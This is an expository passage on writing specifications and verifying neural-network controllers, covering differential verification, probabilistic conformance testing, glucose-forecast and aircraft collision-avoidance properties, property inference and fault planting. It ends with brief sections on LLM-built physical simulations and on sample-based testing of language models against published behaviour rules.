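for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂. The double bars add up the absolute differences. The example network and ReLU(g − i) satisfy this with L = 1 and ε = 0.2. ReLU(g − i) never changes by more than the total change in g and i, and the two differ by at most 0.2 on the same input.

To check the condition, Habeeb and colleagues merge the two controllers into one network that computes the distance between the inputs and the distance between the controllers' outputs. ReLUs can compute both distances because |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). An existing verifier then searches for a pair of inputs that violates the condition. The search took less than a second for each of eight pairs of small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft.

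The next step is to work out how far apart the two machines can drift. Suppose the machine's next state is A times its current state plus B times the controller's output. If the states differ by Dₖ after k steps, then

Dₖ₊₁ ≤ h·Dₖ + ‖B‖ε, where h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

Both machines start in the same state, so after k steps their states differ by at most ‖B‖ε(1 + h + … + hᵏ⁻¹). If the old controller always keeps the machine further than this from any unsafe state, the new one is also safe for k steps.

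This limit can grow quickly. For the rocket-landing model in the paper, ‖A‖ = 1.001 and ‖B‖ = 0.1. With L = 1 and ε = 2, h is 1.101, and the limit is 3.2 after ten steps but about 30,000 after a hundred. The rocket starts at a height of only 60, so a limit of 30,000 is useless. Habeeb and colleagues also tried a system with h = 0.901, for which the limit is 1.3 after ten steps and never exceeds 2.02. They chose it to study values of h below 1. It isn't a realistic rocket, because its height shrinks by a fifth every millisecond. The actual differences were below the limits for both systems, often far below.

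Sometimes only the controllers' final choices matter. The aircraft networks from the first section choose the action with the lowest score. If the scores of two such networks differ by at most 0.1, the networks are certain to agree only when one action's score is more than 0.2 below all the others. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) covers both similar scores and identical choices, as well as a version that accounts for the network's confidence. Calculating bounds directly on the difference between two networks did not help prove that they always make the same choice.

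### Conformance of probabilities

Many systems are partly random, so even two identical cars will not behave exactly alike. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares how often two systems meet a requirement. For the requirement that a car settles in its lane within t seconds, two controllers conform if, for every value of t, their probabilities of meeting it differ by less than a chosen limit c.

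The test runs both systems many times and plots the share of runs that have settled by each time t. It then takes the largest gap between the two curves, λ. With n runs of each system, the confidence in the verdict is about

1 − 2e^(−n(λ − c)²).

If the observed gap is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes 1,476 runs of each system. The program recalculates the confidence after each batch of runs and stops once it is high enough. The formula assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance, so the true confidence is probably somewhat lower.

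Wang and colleagues used the test to compare neural lane-keeping controllers with the optimisation-based controller they were meant to replace. Large networks conformed in settling time, but a small one might not.

Matching probabilities don't mean two systems behave alike in the same situation. One controller could be quick on wet roads and slow on dry ones, and the other the reverse. If half the roads are wet, their curves could be identical. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) instead bounds the distance between the two systems' trajectories with a certain probability. Suppose this distance is at most 1 metre with 95 per cent probability, and the reference car stays more than 1 metre from any obstacle with 99 per cent probability. By the union bound, the other car then avoids a collision with at least 94 per cent probability.

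Wang and colleagues' test can also reveal a poor reference model. They compared a detailed model of a Toyota engine and its controller with a simplified version that other researchers had introduced to make formal verification easier. The requirement was that the air-fuel mixture reach its working range within a given time. The largest gap between the two curves was 1.00, the maximum possible, in every test, because the detailed model usually took longer. The test needed fewer than 40 runs to reject conformance with 99 per cent confidence, even when the permitted difference in probability was 0.4.

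## Choosing which properties to check

Engineers can replace part of the list of properties with a reference model only if they already have one they trust. Otherwise, someone has to write the list. Seshia, Desai and colleagues found surprisingly little published work on how to specify what a network should do in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), although interest in verifying networks was growing quickly.

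### Why the list is hard to write

Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception, such as recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. Geng, Le and colleagues add in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2023) that describing the right inputs by hand would be no easier than programming the task directly, and anyone who could do that would not need the network.

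It is often easier to specify the whole system than the neural network inside it. Seshia and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system, in which a network detects obstacles in camera images and a controller applies the brakes. A moving car must always stay more than a set distance from any obstacle. This requirement is precise, but it doesn't determine the correct output for a given image. Briefly missing a pedestrian may be harmless at 200 metres but could be fatal at 10 metres. The researchers had previously used such requirements to find constraints on the network's inputs, but these constraints only suggest where to look for counterexamples and are not a specification for the network.

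Requirements also come from people with different knowledge. A review of artificial pancreas research by Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, includes the following three:

- The device must use readings from the right person's sensor, even if another patient with a sensor is nearby.
- The algorithm must know about any insulin the patient delivers by hand, or it will underestimate how much is still active.
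- If glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, the pump must stop and stay off until glucose has been above 70 for ten minutes.

A security specialist, a pump engineer and a doctor might each think of one of these and miss the other two. None of the three is a property of the forecasting network, so even checking every property of the network would not cover them.

The most obvious requirement may be impossible to meet. Doctors would like glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, but the review concludes that no algorithm is likely to achieve this with current insulin and sensors. A meal, exercise or a sensor error can change glucose too quickly for the device to respond. Engineers therefore have to limit the requirement to certain conditions of use. In one study the review describes, the patient eats 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate in the first hour and up to 40 grams between the third and fifth hours.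 Each insulin bolus comes within 15 minutes of the meal, and sensor errors are at most 20 mg/dL. A proof under these conditions would not cover someone who eats 200 grams or forgets the bolus. People may also change how they eat once they have the device, making the original conditions less realistic.

### Describing reasonable inputs

A network property needs an input region for the same reason. Ideally, the region would contain exactly the inputs the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that these inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition.

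Kushner and colleagues faced this problem in the glucose study, where they had to describe a reasonable glucose history with linear inequalities. Their limit of 25 mg/dL on the change between readings allowed zigzags that patients rarely produce, but excluded a recorded history with a drop of 29. Raising this limit to 30 and also limiting the difference between consecutive changes to 30 would fix both errors. The zigzag falls by 25 and then rises by 25, a difference of 50, so the second limit would exclude it. In the recorded history, the largest difference is 26, between a fall of 3 and a fall of 29, so both limits would allow it. But someone has to think of the second inequality, and the solver may then return a different unrealistic history that the new limits allow.

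Some conditions can't be written as linear inequalities that must all hold at once. Suppose a patient takes one bolus of 2 units in half an hour, either at the beginning or at the end. Averaging these two histories gives a third with two boluses of 1 unit each. A region defined by linear inequalities is convex, so if it includes the first two histories, it also includes the third, even if no patient ever takes two boluses so close together. The engineer could use a separate region for each bolus time, but that requires more checks.

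Using the training data to define the region doesn't avoid this problem. A common estimate of where a network's outputs are valid, mentioned by Kushner and colleagues, is the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. This hull also contains the history with two boluses if the training data contain the other two histories.

### A useless network that passes

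Even with the right input region, a network can satisfy every property on a sensible list and still be useless. Consider three properties for a glucose forecast y, with past glucose g and insulin dose i as before:

- y stays between 0 and 1.
- y never rises when i increases.
- y never falls when g increases.

The constant network y = 0.5 satisfies all three properties, although it ignores both inputs. It would also satisfy any requirement that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Adding more properties of these kinds would not exclude this network, because they only limit the output or forbid it from changing in the wrong way.

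To exclude constant networks, the list must include a property that requires the output to change. For example, the engineer could require that raising the dose from 0 to 1 at g = 1 lowers the forecast by at least 0.6. The constant network fails this check, while y = ReLU(g − i) passes because its forecast falls from 1 to 0.

The minimum effect is hard to choose because the amount by which insulin lowers glucose differs between people and changes over time in the same person. A minimum that is too high will exclude accurate models of people who respond weakly to insulin, while one that is too low will allow models that badly underestimate insulin's effect.

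### Rules written by engineers

The best-known list of properties in neural network verification is the one for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Cordeiro and colleagues credit the list to the engineers who designed the software. They count nine properties, while Flinkow and colleagues count ten. The engineers could describe the input regions with simple limits because the inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed, whereas a limit on one pixel of a photograph would have no comparable meaning.

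Flinkow and colleagues explain that engineers want to rule out unsafe actions without specifying what a controller does in every situation. For example, the rule against advising "clear of conflict" (no turn) when an intruder is dangerously close still allows any of the four turns.

A network that always advised a strong left turn would obey this rule. But the list also includes the property from the first section about slow intruders at least 55,947 feet away. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, verified a version of it in which the network must advise "clear of conflict". No network that always gives the same advice can satisfy both rules, because one requires "clear of conflict" and the other forbids it. A network could still satisfy both by advising "clear of conflict" beyond 50,000 feet and a strong left turn at shorter distances,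 even when the intruder is on the left.

### General requirements and their coverage

Robustness needs much less expert knowledge. For an image classifier, an engineer needs only some labelled images and a limit on how much each pixel may change. But the resulting property ignores what the classifier is used for. Seshia and colleagues note that some misclassifications matter much more than others. They suggest describing small changes in terms of the scene, such as the position of another car, and generating images from these descriptions. This would test changes that matter on the road, but it requires a reliable way to turn a scene into an image, and they considered the work on this very preliminary.

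Boetius and Leue criticise local properties, which apply only near known inputs, for covering very little of the input space. For the glucose networks, a box spanning a tenth of each input's range covers one part in 10¹⁴ of the space.

Most of the uncovered space may consist of inputs that never occur, so Geng and colleagues looked at real images. They took a test image of a handwritten 1 and found the most similar training image. At least one pixel differed by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the training image by no more than 0.2 per pixel was enough to make the network label it 8. A proof of robustness around the training image can therefore only cover changes smaller than 0.2 per pixel, which excludes the test image. Geng and colleagues report that such regions around training images covered none of the test images.

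Boetius and Leue recommend global properties, which apply to every possible input, because a network will very probably meet inputs unlike any it has seen. Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour for inputs that should never occur in normal operation. The disagreement matters if a global property fails only on meaningless inputs, because the engineer then has to decide whether to repair the network or shrink the region of inputs that the property covers. That decision depends partly on how confidently the engineer can exclude strange inputs, since a broken sensor can produce readings that no healthy sensor would.

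Boetius and Leue describe one compromise in which a classifier can give an extra answer to indicate that its result may not be robust. Two nearby inputs must get the same label unless the classifier gives the extra answer for at least one of them. The classifier can therefore give the extra answer for images of pure noise instead of labeling them. However, a classifier that gives the extra answer for every image also satisfies the property.

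Local properties exclude such trivial solutions better because they can use known answers. Suppose a patient's record has g = 0.9, i = 0.1 and a later reading of 0.8. An engineer can require forecasts between 0.7 and 0.9 for inputs near this record, which rules out y = 0.5. The insulin law covers the whole region but only compares forecasts with each other. A list with both kinds of property is therefore harder to satisfy with a useless network than a list with only one.

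### Inferring properties from the network

Some researchers use programs to find properties of a trained network. Gopinath and colleagues choose an output condition, such as a particular label, and their program searches for a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs that guarantees it. If the pattern specifies every ReLU up to some layer, it corresponds to linear inequalities on the inputs, which define a region where the output condition holds.

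For example, in the network y = ReLU(g − i) + 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5), the starting input g = 0.2, i = 0.6 satisfies the condition y ≤ 0.2. At this input, the first ReLU is inactive and the second is active.

1. A verifier confirms that every input with this pattern satisfies the condition. The formula for y is then 0.4i − 0.2, which is at most 0.2.
2. The program stops specifying the second ReLU. The condition still holds whenever the first is inactive.
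3. The program also stops specifying the first ReLU. The condition now fails, because y can reach 1, so the program restores this part of the pattern.

The result is the rule "if i ≥ g, then y ≤ 0.2". In a larger network, the program drops whole layers from the pattern, starting with the last, until the condition fails. It then tries dropping individual neurons from the layer where this happened. For an aircraft network with six layers of 50 ReLUs, this takes at most 56 calls to the verifier.

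A second method learns from data and uses the verifier much less. It runs the network on many inputs and records which neurons in one layer are active and whether the output satisfies the condition. From these records it builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions such as "Is neuron 12 active?". Each path through the tree that leads only to inputs satisfying the condition becomes a candidate rule, and the verifier checks the most promising ones.

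Gopinath and colleagues applied this to an aircraft network with 384,221 labelled inputs. One rule for "clear of conflict" matched 109,417 of them, or 28 per cent. The verifier rejected the original rule but proved a narrower version after two rounds of refinement. The researchers also proved 3,600 rules about regions of the input space, each in about a minute.

In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) turned the method into a tool that can also use numerical limits on the neurons' values. They tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits. A rule's precision is the share of the test images matching it that the network correctly reads as the rule's digit. Its recall is the share of the network's correct readings of that digit that the rule matches. A rule for the digit 5 had 100 per cent precision and 78 per cent recall, while a rule for the digit 2 had 95 per cent precision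 and only 18 per cent recall.

A proof from Prophecy can cover much less than the rule suggests. The tool first tries to prove the rule for a region around all the training examples that match it. If this fails, the tool restricts the proof to the hidden layer's values for a single example, and if that also fails, to a single input. The last attempt always succeeds because the network is already known to handle that input correctly. An engineer therefore has to check which region the final proof covers.

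Geng and colleagues use a simpler method to find a pattern for each digit. They run the network on all the training images of a digit and record which neurons are active for at least 99 per cent of them and which are inactive for at least 99 per cent. The other neurons may be in either state. For the digit 1, the verifier proved that every possible input with this pattern gets the label 1. The pattern occurs in 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, which is the paper's headline figure of 84 per cent. For the other digits, between 71 and 82 per cent of the test images matched their patterns.

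The 99 per cent threshold is a compromise. At 100 per cent, the pattern specifies fewer neurons, so it matches 1,124 test images of a 1. But it also matches eight images of other digits, and the verifier found inputs that match the pattern but get the wrong label. At 90 per cent, the pattern is so specific that it matches only 126 images of a 1.

### What a network does and what it should do

An inferred property may describe either a network's correct behaviour or its mistakes. In the example network, suppose the chosen condition is that extra insulin raises the forecast. When the first ReLU is inactive and the second is active, y = 0.4i − 0.2, which rises with i. The program would infer the rule "if i is above 0.5 and at least as large as g, more insulin raises the forecast". A verifier could prove that the network follows this rule, although insulin has the opposite effect. If an engineer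 added the rule to the specification, the flawed network would pass and the corrected network, y = ReLU(g − i), would fail.

The pattern for the digit 1 has a similar weakness. Geng and colleagues suggest that it is, to some extent, a reasonable, machine-checkable definition of the digit. But the proof establishes only that the network labels images with the pattern as 1, not that those images show a 1. If someone had swapped the labels of all the 1s and 7s before training, the same method would probably have found an equally good pattern for "1" in images of 7s. The definition also refers to particular neurons in one network, so it can't serve as a requirement for a replacement network.

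An expert can decide whether an inferred rule is also a good requirement. Gopinath and colleagues showed some of their rules to specialists in the aircraft system. One rule covered encounters at 48,608 feet with two particular angles, where the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. The specialists confirmed that the rule was valid and said it was new to them. At five minutes per rule, checking all 3,600 proved rules this way would take 300 hours.

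Prophecy can also use the true labels of the training images to look for patterns that accompany mistakes. One such rule for the digit network had a precision of 80 per cent and a recall of 30 per cent on test images. It could flag likely wrong answers, but only for kinds of mistakes that people have already labelled.

Inferred rules can speed up other proofs even if nobody would want them as requirements. Proving directly that an aircraft network meets engineers' requirement to output "clear of conflict" for distant intruders took 31 minutes. Gopinath and colleagues reduced this to 7 minutes by using an inferred pattern in the fifth layer as an intermediate step. They proved that these inputs produce the pattern and that the pattern leads to the required output.

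### Measuring how much a list catches

Engineers who verify digital circuits use coverage goals to judge their tests, for example by requiring that the tests trigger certain conditions in the circuit. Seshia and colleagues expected coverage to be useful for neural networks too, but wrote in 2018 that it was still unclear what kind was needed. One possible measure is the share of realistic inputs that a property applies to, such as the 84 per cent for the digit 1. This does not measure whether checking the property would reveal a serious fault.

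Planting faults tests this more directly, and software engineers often judge their tests this way. The following table lists faults introduced one at a time into the correct network y = ReLU(g − i) and shows whether each faulty network satisfies the three properties that y = 0.5 satisfied.

| Fault | Faulty network | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin has the wrong sign | ReLU(g + i) | Upper limit and insulin law |
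| Output is doubled | 2·ReLU(g − i) | Upper limit |
| Insulin has an extra path | ReLU(g − i) + 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5) | Insulin law |
| Output is halved | 0.5·ReLU(g − i) | None |
| Insulin's weight is ten times too small | ReLU(g − 0.1i) | None |
| Glucose is disconnected | ReLU(−i) | None |

The list catches three of the six faults. In the other three, a full dose at g = 1 lowers the forecast by only 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so adding a requirement that it fall by at least 0.6 catches them too.

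Planting faults can reveal gaps in a list of properties, but a perfect score shows only that the list catches the faults the engineer planted. For example, the faulty network y = ReLU(2g − 1 − i) satisfies all four properties because it gives the same forecasts as the correct network at g = 1, but it forecasts zero whenever g is 0.5 or less.

Real faults also reveal gaps. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked language models to build simulations of physical devices from descriptions and measurements. The simulations were assembled from standard components such as motors and springs, not trained networks, but deciding whether to accept them raised the same problem. One simulation of an electric drive matched the measurements almost to within the sensor noise, including in five experiments the language model had never seen. But the simulated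 drive created energy, drawing 32.9 kilojoules of electricity and delivering 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

The fault came from fitting one physical constant to the data as two separate numbers. Other errors compensated for the difference, so more measurements of the same kind would not have exposed it. Comparing the power going into the motor's coupling with the power coming out did expose it. Frochte and Schmidt added this check only after finding a simulation for which the earlier checks gave the wrong result. They added the study's other new checks in a similar way, and applied each new check to every simulation it suited.

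Writing a requirement down also affected the results. The instructions stated the noise level, but in most of the failed attempts that could be graded, the simulation fitted even its own training data too poorly. When Frochte and Schmidt stated the acceptance threshold explicitly, the language models compared their results with it and more simulations passed.

A language model could also draft the list of properties, but this would be risky if the same model built the system. A model that built the system without requiring the two numbers to be equal might also leave the energy balance off the list. Someone who knows the device would still have to review the list.

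### Written rules for language models

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their language models should behave. The rules are in ordinary language because nobody has a formula for an honest answer or a harmful request, just as nobody has one for a picture of a pedestrian. Without a formula, a verifier has no margin to calculate, so testers write prompts, collect the model's responses and ask people or another language model to judge whether the responses follow the rules.

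Testing only samples a model's behaviour. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no violations, and the judges make no mistakes, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below 0.1 per cent for prompts from the same source. A million conversations could still include up to about 1,000 violations. The estimate also doesn't apply to users who deliberately search for prompts that make the model break the rules, so even a perfect test score doesn't prove that the model will comply on every possible input.
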